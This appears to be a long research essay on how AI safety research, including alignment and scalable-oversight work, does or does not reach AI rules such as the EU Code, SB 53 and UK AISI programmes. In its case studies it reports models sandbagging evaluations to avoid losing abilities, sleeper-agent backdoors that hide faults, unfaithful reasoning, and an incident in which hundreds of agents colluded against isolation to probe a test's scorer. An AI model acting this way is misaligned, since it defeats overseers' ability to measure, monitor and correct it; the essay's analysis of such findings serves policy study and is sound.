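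Overton's software may miss citations of AI papers that exist only as preprints, even when a ministry gives the full title. According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, the software looks for paragraphs that resemble references and searches for the papers in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Overton aims to find at least 80% of references, with at least 98% of matches correct, but the software can't match a paper that Crossref doesn't index. Many AI papers circulate on the preprint server arXiv, which registers its identifiers with another agency, DataCite, as the record for *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, 2026) shows.

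### Which papers international bodies cite

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied documents that intergovernmental organisations, such as the United Nations and the World Bank, published between 2015 and 2023. They linked 230,737 papers cited in these documents to records of the papers' authors. Policy documents directly cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015, but 93.3% were connected to a policy document through a chain of citations.

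The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Asatani and colleagues followed citations in either direction. Suppose a paper on debate cites a famous machine learning paper, and a United Nations report cites the famous paper too. The debate paper is then two steps from policy because of what it cites, even if nobody at the United Nations has heard of it. Counted this way, 71.2% of information science papers were connected to policy within three steps.

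A paper that cited no work already cited in policy documents had a 0.25% chance of being cited directly in one, while a paper that cited more than eight such works had a chance of about 30%. The chance also exceeded 10% if any author had at least eight earlier papers with policy citations. These are correlations, so adding such references to a paper wouldn't by itself attract policy citations, because papers that cite policy-relevant work are usually about policy-relevant subjects.

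Citations were also concentrated on a few people, though less so in AI than in climate modelling. In climate modelling, 258 scientists, or 0.62% of the authors with policy citations, accounted for 30% of the papers that policy documents cited. In the field that Asatani and colleagues call "Data Science & AI", 3.5% of authors accounted for the same share. Both figures divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Many of the leading climate modellers had written papers together, but the 300 most-cited AI authors had no such core. The organisations that cited AI research had no dominant hub either.

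No small circle of established authors controls access to international bodies, so a new oversight researcher may find it easier to get noticed than a newcomer to climate science would. But officials also have no obvious group of trusted people who could bring them a new result. Asatani and colleagues suggest that a dispersed field may offer policymakers a wider range of views but take longer to combine them into advice.

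### Standing or content

Asatani and colleagues tested whether policy documents cited the leading climate modellers more often simply because the modellers wrote about more relevant subjects. They used software to compare abstracts and match the modellers' papers with similar ones by other scientists. The papers in each pair shared no authors and appeared within a year of each other. Policy documents cited the leading modeller's paper in 50.1% of the 2,450 pairs and the other paper in 28.1%.

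Asatani and colleagues conclude that an author's standing increases the use of their work, perhaps through close relationships with policymakers. This is plausible, since 97 of the 258 influential scientists had contributed to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. But the comparison is partly circular. The study classed scientists as influential because policy documents had cited many of their papers, and it probably counted some of those citations again in the matched comparison. A better test would identify the influential scientists from earlier citations and compare only papers they published afterwards.

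Papers with similar abstracts can also differ in quality, since one may have better data or answer an official's question more clearly. The 28.1% rate for less prominent authors is many times the rate for science as a whole, so a paper's subject probably matters at least as much as who wrote it.

### What AI policy documents cite

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, studied AI specifically, using nearly 10,000 policy documents and more than 1.6 million links to research articles. They sorted the routes from article to document into four types, by whether the influence was direct or indirect and whether there was a reinforcing effect. In an indirect route, for example, a ministry might cite an international report that cites the article.

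Indirect influence was important and often passed through intergovernmental bodies. Research from EU countries mainly informed policymaking by the EU and these bodies, while American research informed policymaking in the US and abroad. Cao and colleagues also found that AI policy draws substantially on the social sciences, though the role of the natural sciences is growing. Counting only direct citations to technical papers would therefore miss much of the research behind AI policy.

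Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, found that AI policy documents mostly cite research in high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They also used Overton, which finds journal articles more easily than preprints, so the result probably reflects, to some extent, both officials' preference for prestigious journals and a bias in the software. Oversight researchers often publish preprints and conference papers, so officials may overlook their work, or Overton may miss citations to it.

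Giziński, Kuźba and colleagues (2021), in *MAIR*, avoided this problem by searching 196 AI policy documents for each of 164,105 AI papers on arXiv, using either the paper's arXiv number or its title together with an author's name. Only 37 of the documents cited any of the papers, and together they cited 146, or about 0.09% of the papers. That rate isn't comparable with Asatani and colleagues' 0.71%, because a paper has far fewer chances to be cited in 196 documents than in a database of millions.

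Giziński and colleagues collected 742 papers on explainable AI, which tries to show why a model produced a particular output. Seven policy documents cited 16 of these papers, so at least 2.2% were cited, roughly 24 times the study's rate for AI papers in general. A technical subfield can therefore attract unusual attention from people who write about policy. We can't tell from the counts whether the papers made explainability a policy concern or policymakers who were already concerned went looking for the papers. The documents also date from 2021 or earlier, before most of the oversight experiments.

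No published study appears to have counted policy citations to alignment papers, or to scalable oversight papers specifically. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) has the closest figures for conference papers. It covers 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 in every field. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 4.38% of the journal articles and 0.43% of the conference papers. The rate was 0.93% for mathematics and computer science combined and 12.34% for the social sciences and humanities.

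### What a count of zero would mean

Suppose somebody searched Overton for 200 papers on scalable oversight and found no direct citations from intergovernmental organisations. It would be tempting to conclude that international policymakers ignore the field. But if each paper had the average chance of 0.71%, and the citations were independent of one another, the probability of finding none would be

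$$(1 - 0.0071)^{200} \approx 0.24$$

or about 24%. An ordinary set of 200 papers, neither more nor less visible than the rest of science, would produce the same silence about one time in four. The answer changes with the rate:

| Chance of a policy citation per paper | Source of the rate | Chance of no citations to 200 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Asatani and colleagues: papers that cite no work already cited in policy | 61% |
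| 0.43% | Fang and colleagues: conference papers in all fields | 42% |
| 0.71% | Asatani and colleagues: all papers since 2015 | 24% |
| 0.93% | Fang and colleagues: mathematics and computer science | 15% |

Asatani and colleagues' rates cover only intergovernmental documents, while Fang and colleagues' rates cover policy documents of every kind.

Assuming that papers are cited independently is generous, because an official who finds one paper on debate will probably find others in its reference list and may cite several together. In an extreme case, the 200 papers might form 40 groups of five, where each group has a 0.71% chance that a document cites all five papers and otherwise gets no citations. The chance that none of the 200 papers is cited would then be 75%.

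Assuming that every paper has the same chance of being cited in policy can mislead in the other direction. If just ten of the 200 papers cited more than eight works already cited in policy, and each of those ten therefore had a 30% chance of a policy citation, the probability that none of them received one would be only about 3%, so a count of zero would be surprising. Interpreting a zero therefore requires checking what the papers cite.

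Older publications are also more likely to have been cited in policy documents, because citations take years to accumulate. Fang and colleagues found policy citations for 6.47% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019. Policy documents have had little time to cite debate experiments published in 2026.

Finding no policy citations among 200 oversight papers could still show that the field isn't prominent in policy. If oversight papers were ten times as likely as the average paper to receive a policy citation, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million, assuming independence. Showing that the field is less visible than average science would require a larger sample. At the average rate of 0.71%, the chance of finding no citations falls below 5% only once the sample reaches 421 papers.

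### Citations without influence, and influence without citations

Even a high citation count would not show how policy documents used the research. Bornmann and colleagues distinguish between using research to solve a problem, gradually absorbing it into one's thinking, and citing it to argue for or against an idea. A database records all three in the same way. In their climate data, the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that appears in a database of climate disinformation, had cited 12,914 climate papers, more than the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had. Heartland's positions are hardly evidence that those papers influenced it.

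There is some evidence that citations reflect influence on policy. Szomszor and Adie found that Overton's counts agree with what British researchers reported to their funders about their policy influence. In some disciplines, the counts also correlated with expert reviewers' scores for the wider impact of research. Adie founded Overton, so he has an interest in this result. They thought the database had enough citations for useful analysis in areas including health, economics and the environment, but neither finding shows that citations are a good measure of the influence of AI research.

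A lack of direct citations can even be a sign of good practice. Bornmann and colleagues argue that policy documents shouldn't rely on single studies, because each study's results depend too much on its data and methods. They want officials to use reviews that establish which findings are robust instead. In debate training, for example, two similar experiments reached opposite conclusions about reward hacking. An official who cited a careful review of both would be better informed than one who cited either paper, but neither experiment would get a direct citation. Oversight researchers who want policymakers to use their results might therefore do more good by writing such a review than by publishing another experiment.

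Research can influence policy without being cited. Geoffrey Irving helped write the debate safety case while working at a government institute, and no citation database records what he told his colleagues there. Asatani and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such informal exchanges. Tracing a particular finding into the text of a rule requires other evidence, such as successive drafts or the drafters' accounts.

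A wider search can recover some of what formal citations miss. The United Nations University (UNU) uses Overton to look for documents that mention one of its institutes by name without citing a paper, and for documents that cite its work indirectly, through another document. A similar search for oversight research could use the distinctive term "scalable oversight", but searching for the oversight method called "debate" would also return nearly every parliamentary transcript in the database.

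## Technical findings traced into AI rules

Comparing successive drafts of a rule can reveal influence that citation counts miss. If a phrase first appears in a later draft, we can look for its source. But people who look for influence tend to find it, so a claim that a finding influenced a rule should pass four tests. The finding must have come before the wording, and the drafters must have known about it. The wording must match something specific in the finding, because a general worry about AI could have many other sources. And no simpler cause, such as a company's existing practice or a recent accident, should explain the rule equally well.

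The last test is the hardest to pass, because officials rarely publish why they chose particular words. It also matters whether the research supplied a way to measure something, proof that something does harm, or, as an oversight demonstration does, proof that a remedy works.

### Four apparent successes

Training-compute thresholds rest on a measurement. By 2020 researchers had shown that language models improve predictably as developers spend more computing power on training them. They could also estimate that power from two numbers. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the number of operations is roughly

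$$C \approx 6ND$$

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure that October, and California's SB 53 uses it too. The dates and the matching number are consistent with the paper having influenced these rules, but an official who wanted a round figure above the largest existing models could have chosen 10^26 independently. The research supplied operations as the unit for the thresholds, but it probably didn't create the wish to regulate.

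It also left a gap in enforcement. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what was technically possible, and found no method for verifying whether somebody is training a large model. The measurement may also become less useful over time. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that hundreds of models could exceed the EU threshold within a few years.

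*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, demonstrated harm by testing three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female on 1,270 photographs of African and European parliamentarians. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The audit probably doesn't fully explain San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city agencies, though it often gets credit for it. The ordinance cites both racial injustice and continuous government monitoring, and a perfectly accurate system could make the monitoring worse. The ban was also part of a broader law on surveillance equipment, of a kind that civil liberties groups were already promoting.

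A law that Washington State passed in 2020 matches Buolamwini and Gebru's audit more closely. It makes public agencies require their facial recognition suppliers to let outsiders test for unfair differences between groups, and it lists skin tone, which the audit used to sort photographs, among the characteristics to compare. Microsoft, one of the three companies audited, supported the law, and the senator who sponsored it worked at Microsoft. The law's supporters therefore very probably knew about the audit, but Microsoft also had a commercial reason to prefer testing to a ban. The audit plausibly shaped what testers must look for, and lobbying helps explain why the state chose testing.

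Replication probably helped too. Police use software to identify people, a task *Gender Shades* didn't test. In December 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some racial groups as for others. Washington's lawmakers therefore didn't have to rely on one academic paper when they legislated. No government body has run a similar follow-up to an experiment on debate.

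*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., January 2023) offered a partial remedy. It describes software that divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step and makes the model more likely to choose green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green tokens. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one text in 50,000, so it is good evidence of a watermark. But if somebody replaces half the tokens at random, the expected count falls to 115, and about one unmarked text in 50 would have at least that many by chance.

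This paper cannot be the origin of the first labelling duties, because China's rules on synthetic media took effect two weeks before it appeared. Watermarks for images are also decades older than the paper. The research may have had more influence on the exceptions. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, but only as far as this is technically feasible. That limit could reflect the published attacks on watermarks and the wider doubts about them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) says experts dispute whether anyone can reliably watermark AI output, especially text. The limit could also reflect legislators' ordinary caution.

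Dangerous-capability evaluations have the best documented link to the drafters of AI rules. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models for abilities such as cyber-attack, manipulation, weapons acquisition, long-term planning and awareness of their own situation. The EU's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, November 2024) lists all of these as dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, who both co-wrote the paper, were among the Code's drafters. However, several companies were already running such tests, and the drafters say they began by reviewing existing best practice, so the list may have come from company practice instead. But company practice isn't an independent explanation, because people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had helped write the paper.

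A finding can also influence policy without being sound. Guha and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to obtain them. Press coverage of such reports contributed to proposals to license large models or restrict open ones. Guha and colleagues showed that Wikipedia gave substantially similar guidance. The exercise couldn't establish how much the chatbots added to what was already available, though later models may well be more dangerous.

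### A security report with levels in it

None of these cases involved a demanding remedy that companies had yet to adopt. The closest precedent is in the EU Code's cybersecurity rules. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) committed signatories to at least RAND's third level.

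The final Code no longer requires that level by name, but signatories must still protect unreleased models against groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. RAND's description of the attacker for that level is almost identical, with the budget in dollars. The Code also names RAND's report as an example of relevant guidance. This link easily passes the first three tests. The fourth is less of a problem than usual, because a simpler cause, such as general concern about theft, would not have produced the same attacker with the same budget.

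The drafters explained that RAND's levels helped them address respondents' complaints that earlier security measures were too prescriptive. A target level let them require a result while leaving companies to choose the tools. Oversight research has no comparable scale. Engels and colleagues measured how often oversight fails as the gap between overseer and model grows, which could be a starting point, but their games are far from anything a company could certify.

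### Alignment research in the EU Code

The Code contains language from alignment research. The phrase "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" is the easiest to trace because it is too unusual to be a coincidence.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) argues that tests alone can't show that a powerful system is safe. It proposes combining a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, later chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

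| Version of the Code | Date | Treatment of such guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Absent from the list of safety mitigations |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Signatories "are encouraged to consider" them |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | An example of what to implement as necessary |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | An example of a safety mitigation |

The date of the first draft comes from CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the date of the second from the European Commission, and the date of the third from CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second draft's wording is in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

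Bengio, or somebody who knew his work, most likely added the phrase. Its inclusion would then reflect both who drafted the Code and the influence of research, since research usually reaches a text through a person. But such a success can mean little. No version of the Code made the technique compulsory, and Dalrymple and colleagues had written a position paper rather than demonstrated a remedy on a frontier model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Bengio also helped write, acknowledges that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

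The second draft also added a reference to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, to the measure on drawing out a model's full abilities. Van der Weij and colleagues had shown in June 2024 that language models could underperform selectively. Two weeks before the second draft, Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic when it learned that high scores would lead its developers to remove its abilities. The timing makes a link to either paper plausible but doesn't prove one. The drafters name no study, and they attribute most of their changes in that part of the Code to requests for clarification.

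The final Code's example of "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" is a looser match. It appears under the filtering of training data and is missing from the third draft's version of that item. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that models often relied on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. That finding proves there is a problem but doesn't show that filtering data would solve it, so the remedy in the Code must have come from somewhere else.

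The Code has listed collusion between models since its first draft, as a tendency that could make a model dangerous. The term is too common to trace to a particular source. Collusion matters for debate because a judge learns little if the two debaters cooperate, but the Code includes no suggestions for preventing it.

A less conspicuous passage in the Code may be the best trace of an alignment experiment. It requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, and gives the example that training on bad behaviour might make future bad behaviour harder to identify. Hubinger and colleagues had reported this effect in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They built models that wrote insecure code when they saw a trigger, then trained the models on examples meant to provoke the fault. The models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and so hid the fault better.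 The idea is specific and the finding came first, but there is no public record of who suggested it for the Code.

### A search for scalable oversight

Debate, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong supervision do not appear as methods in the final Code. The AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and NIST's main framework for AI risk don't name them either. The closest provisions are more general:

| Document | Closest provision | Force |
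|---|---|---|
| AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems; a recital mentions "alignment with human intent" | Binding, but the oversight duty concerns uses such as hiring, not frontier models as such |
| EU Code | Defences against a model that subverts its other safeguards | An example that signatories may follow |
| SB 53 | Developers must describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight | Binding, but developers choose the approach |
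| RAISE Act | Largely follows SB 53 | Binding from 2027 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations should define and document human oversight | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for organisations that develop or use AI | Voluntary, with certification |

One provision of SB 53 covers behavior much like that studied in laboratory experiments. A developer must report to the state if a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The duty excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, so the drafters evidently knew that researchers run such tests. By 2025 several teams had published experiments in which models deceived their overseers, and an expert report commissioned by the governor had discussed them three months before he signed the law.

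Standards bodies are further behind. CSIS explains that the AI Act is a form of product safety law and relies heavily on standards from the European committees CEN and CENELEC. The Commission originally asked them for standards on high-risk systems, with human oversight as one of the topics. That work covers matters such as whether an operator can understand and stop a system, but not how the developer of a frontier model should judge research that the operator can't check. ISO/IEC 42001 is even more general, because it is used to certify how an organisation manages AI and sets no performance level for any oversight method.

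Rule-makers have drawn on alignment research that demonstrates problems, such as deception, sandbagging and hidden reasoning, more readily than on research that demonstrates remedies. Timing may partly explain this. The final Code predates the 2026 experiments on debate, so their absence from it is no evidence of how drafters would have received them. But a lack of results can't be the only reason debate is absent, because the theoretical proposal for it dates from 2018, and Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal entered the Code within seven months of publication without any comparable experiments.

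### Companies, lobbyists and drafters

Company practice explains much of the Code. The drafters say the first version drew on existing best practices, nearly 430 submissions, a workshop for AI companies and earlier international commitments. They also mention literature on AI governance. This process made a method that no company used less likely to be included, unless a drafter already knew about it.

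Lobbying could explain some of what disappeared from the drafts. The second draft committed signatories to "state-of-the-art" safety mitigations, which it defined partly by relevant research findings, and the third draft kept the requirement. The final Code commits them only to "appropriate" mitigations. The earlier wording would have given the AI Office a stronger basis for asking why a company ignored a successful experiment on critics. AI companies had their own workshops with the drafters, so it is reasonable to suspect that they influenced the change. But the Act's duty to mitigate risk doesn't mention the state of the art, so the drafters may simply have brought the Code into line with the Act.

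The second draft also had numerical targets, including that larger companies devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research and that independent or repeated work reproduce half of the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risks. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped all such targets. The drafters explained that one group of them was inflexible and vulnerable to "specification gaming", AI researchers' term for satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. The drafters apparently drew on alignment research to argue for removing a requirement that might have funded more of it.

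It is hard to separate any of this from the drafters' own backgrounds. Bengio and Anderljung had written about the measures they were now considering. So had Anka Reuel, *Position*'s lead author, who became a vice-chair of the working group on governance. This helps researchers who can get appointed to such a group, and it suggests that the influence of anyone else's paper depends partly on whether one of a dozen or so people happens to value it.

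### Rules that outrun the research

Reuel and colleagues found that AI rules often influence technical work. Governments had already required or proposed things that nobody could do reliably. The AI Act requires model evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but for many risks no evaluation existed, and experts disagreed about what the existing ones measured. American policy called for ways to detect synthetic content, which is hard to detect without a watermark. Chinese rules told providers to stop their recommendation systems from spreading "negative information", but the available techniques for giving models values worked imperfectly and users could get around them.

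In these cases the law created demand for research. This complicates the first tracing test, since a successful experiment published after a rule may be a response to it. This demand also gives researchers a reason to look for duties that companies can't yet meet. Reuel and colleagues recommend looking for such duties, along with having more technical staff in government.

Guha and colleagues are more worried about the rules themselves. They ask whether compliance is possible and whether it would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. They warn that if either answer is no, regulation may only appear to address the harm, or may have perverse effects. A duty to "effectively supervise" AI agents that do research would currently be open to this objection, because a company could assign a reviewer who doesn't understand the work and claim to have complied.

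The 1970 standard for car emissions showed that a rule can reasonably demand something new, but an inspector could measure a car's exhaust. When people can't check an AI system's work, neither the company nor the regulator can be sure that the oversight method succeeded.

The first draft of the Code would have required companies to state where no adequate mitigation yet existed for a risk. The final version calls for the limitations of the mitigations a company has adopted, which is useful but gives less prominence to risks that lack adequate mitigation.

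### The attack on Hugging Face

Incidents are the strongest alternative to research as an explanation for new rules. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face allows a rough comparison of the two, because researchers had already warned about many of the behaviours involved.

METR reported in August 2026, after an independent investigation, that about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Researchers had for years studied models that exploit their graders, and the EU Code had listed collusion as a danger since 2024.

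The political reaction was quick, but some of what followed was already on its way:

| Response in 2026 | Under way before the attack? |
|---|---|
| AI Office gains enforcement powers, 2 August | Yes, the AI Act had fixed the date |
| California enacts SB 813, 9 September | Yes, legislators had been debating it since 2025 |
| US Senate inquiry into OpenAI, September | No, the breach prompted it |
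| White House accord with six companies, 29 September | No public sign of it |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed 30 September | Possibly |
| AI Office's second questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, 6 November | No, they asked about incidents |

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry became public after the attack, but Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so the date it became public is a poor guide to what prompted it. The White House accord is also hard to attribute to the attack, since Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own and its chief executive had called for slower development two weeks earlier. The best evidence of an effect comes from the Senate inquiry, which Senator Josh Hawley opened specifically over the breach, and the Commission's November questions.

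The incident did more to speed up AI rules in four months than the papers had done in years. Its effect on the content of the rules is less clear. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are standard corporate governance measures that could have followed almost any scandal. No public response to the attack has required a particular method for overseeing agents.

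Research still affected how officials could understand what had happened. METR and Redwood Research could investigate because they had spent years studying how AI agents behave. In November, the Commission asked whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, using a concept that safety researchers had developed before the attack.

After hundreds of agents cooperated without permission in this incident, a regulator considering a rule that relies on debate would also have good reason to ask whether two debaters, often copies of the same model, might do the same. None of the debate experiments described earlier tested debaters that were trying to collude.

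## Safety institutes and scientific reports as go-betweens

An official who wanted to know whether two AI debaters might collude would probably start by asking a colleague at a government safety institute or checking a report that summarises AI research for governments. These go-betweens exist to tell officials about research, so they should be good at informing them, which citation counts suggest the field does poorly. But someone with legal power still has to act on the information.

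### The British institute's alignment team

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the government's science and technology department, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. It isn't a regulator, so it can't order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or adopt an oversight method. Britain also has no statute on frontier models that another body could enforce on the institute's advice.

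In 2024, UK AISI announced that it would become a hub for sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then. It took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, so AI researchers got the idea from a government text before officials read about it in any scientific report. The institute thought full safety cases for such models were not yet possible, but it wanted the sketches to be detailed, even if that meant guessing, because readers can find flaws more easily in a specific argument than in a general one. Two frontier AI companies had already agreed to collaborate.

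The institute's alignment team then used the sketches to choose research problems. In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI describes writing out the argument a developer would need, finding the claims nobody can yet support, and turning them into problems for specialists who don't currently work on alignment. The team started with debate. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on the agent having learned to debate well in training, which won't happen if it never tries its best strategies. The team therefore asks researchers to train models to hold back in this way and then look for remedies. It also asks for tests of debate with human judges.

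Jang and colleagues have since trained models to resist reinforcement learning. Carro and colleagues have tested debate on people, but not with the prover-estimator protocol the agenda emphasises. Either team might have done the same work without the agenda. Still, the agenda identifies missing evidence far more precisely than a statute that refers to the state of the art.

The team wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI," where AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. It also acknowledged that, in theory, debate would not make models approximately honest until the obfuscated arguments problem was solved. It chose honesty as its first goal partly because honesty is easier to define precisely than other aspects of alignment, and because an honest system could safely help with the rest of the research. One commenter on the agenda didn't expect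 debate to work out but thought research on its subproblems would be useful anyway.

### Sixty grants

The institute also funds outside research on these problems. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) announced a fund of over £15 million on 30 July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and supported about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project lists grants from £50,000 to £1 million.

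Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applicants competed for the funding, so about one in 13 succeeded. Griffin names LawZero's "Scientist AI" as one of the funded projects. This system would have no goals of its own and could judge whether another AI's proposed action is safe.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the fund's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, is also an adviser. These overlaps are common in a small field and aren't evidence of favouritism, but they make it harder to present the fund as a wholly independent check on the industry.

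Ministers have mostly described the fund as a way to build trust in AI so that more people will use it. At the launch, the UK government called a lack of trust one of the largest barriers to adoption and didn't present the research as preparation for a rule. This complicates the hypothesis that law drives oversight research, because here public funding drives it without any apparent plan for a law.

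Some of the expertise has already moved to Resolution. Its $160 million grant is more than four times the size of the British fund, at the exchange rate Transformer used. Officials can still ask Irving for advice, but he no longer works alongside them.

### What the reports tell officials

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), cites more than 1,300 works and makes no policy recommendations. Experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advised on it, and UK AISI provides part of its secretariat.

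The report's section on technical safeguards has two sentences on methods that help people evaluate complex work with AI assistance. Bengio's team cites nine works, five of them marked as coming from AI companies, and concludes that the methods "currently have limited reliability". The team adds that the public doesn't know how far developers use them to train their most advanced models. Safety cases get a short entry in a table of ways to analyse risk, with a warning that not every method in the table will suit every developer. The report also says there is no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore write a safety case that nobody outside the company has a duty to judge.

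*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) goes into more detail. It was written around an April 2025 conference with over 100 participants from 11 countries. It cites Irving's original proposal for debate and later work by Julian Michael and colleagues, and calls for better debate protocols. It also warns that such methods "might not scale to superhuman systems". On safety cases, it cites Joshua Clymer's work and *Safety cases for frontier AI*.

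The question had changed by the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It says that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations. The people in charge may then struggle to understand the system meant to keep them in control, so one of the report's priorities is to verify that the supervising AI is trustworthy. Elasky and colleagues' experiment is a small step toward this.

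Casper and Mindermann also argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On that view, a regulator could achieve more by enforcing methods that already work than by waiting for a breakthrough in debate. The argument is weaker for work that nobody can check, because there is no established method to enforce.

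The International AI Safety Report and the Consensus share contributors and draw on each other, so an official who finds the same conclusion in both series shouldn't treat it as two independent findings. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and helped steer both editions of the Consensus. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, also worked on the 2026 report.

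### How far three ideas travelled

Debate was a research proposal in 2018 and had reached the Singapore Consensus by 2025, but it has not entered any AI law or code. This is probably not because drafters were unaware of it. Bengio, the EU Code's most senior drafter on mitigations, was on the committee that planned the Consensus in April 2025. That was between the Code's third draft and its final version, so he very likely knew about debate in time to add it.

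The Code did include "guaranteed safe" AI, although that approach was no more ready than debate. The more obvious difference is that Bengio, who led a drafting group, had co-written the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, while nobody who had proposed debate led a group.

Debate did reach one kind of government text: UK AISI's agenda and the funding programme that followed. These can determine what researchers study, but they can't require a company to do anything.

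The International AI Safety Report's vocabulary was more influential. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human authority, as a malfunction, which is an unusual use of the word. The experts who advised California's governor drew on the first edition in their June 2025 report. Two of their lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also belong to the writing group of the 2026 international report. In July, Senator Scott Wiener added transparency requirements to SB 53. The enacted law's opening findings credit the governor's experts, name malicious uses and malfunctions as sources of catastrophic risk, and mention loss of control.

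This is a fairly clear route from a scientific report to a statute, but findings impose no duties. The research that reached the statute described a problem rather than a remedy, as did most of the research reflected in the EU Code.

A third idea may have influenced a regulator's questions rather than a rule. Casper and Mindermann's priorities include keeping a model's chain of thought readable so that people can monitor it. Their contributors include Lisa Soder of the EU's AI Office, who had earlier co-written *Position* with Anka Reuel. Four months later, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Soder's involvement and the timing are consistent with influence, but OpenAI's announcement about its new model in September is a simpler explanation, since any official who follows the industry would have seen it.

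### Technical knowledge and a hand in the text

Officials in Washington, Brussels and London have built quite different go-betweens:

| Body | Knowledge of oversight research | Power over rules |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's alignment team | Deep, including its own work on debate | None; it advises and funds |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mainly in testing for misuse and security risks | Voluntary guidance |
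| EU scientific panel | Depends on its members | Can formally alert the AI Office, but doesn't write rules |
| Chairs of the EU Code | Strong in several areas of AI safety | Drafted the text that the Commission and the AI Board confirmed |

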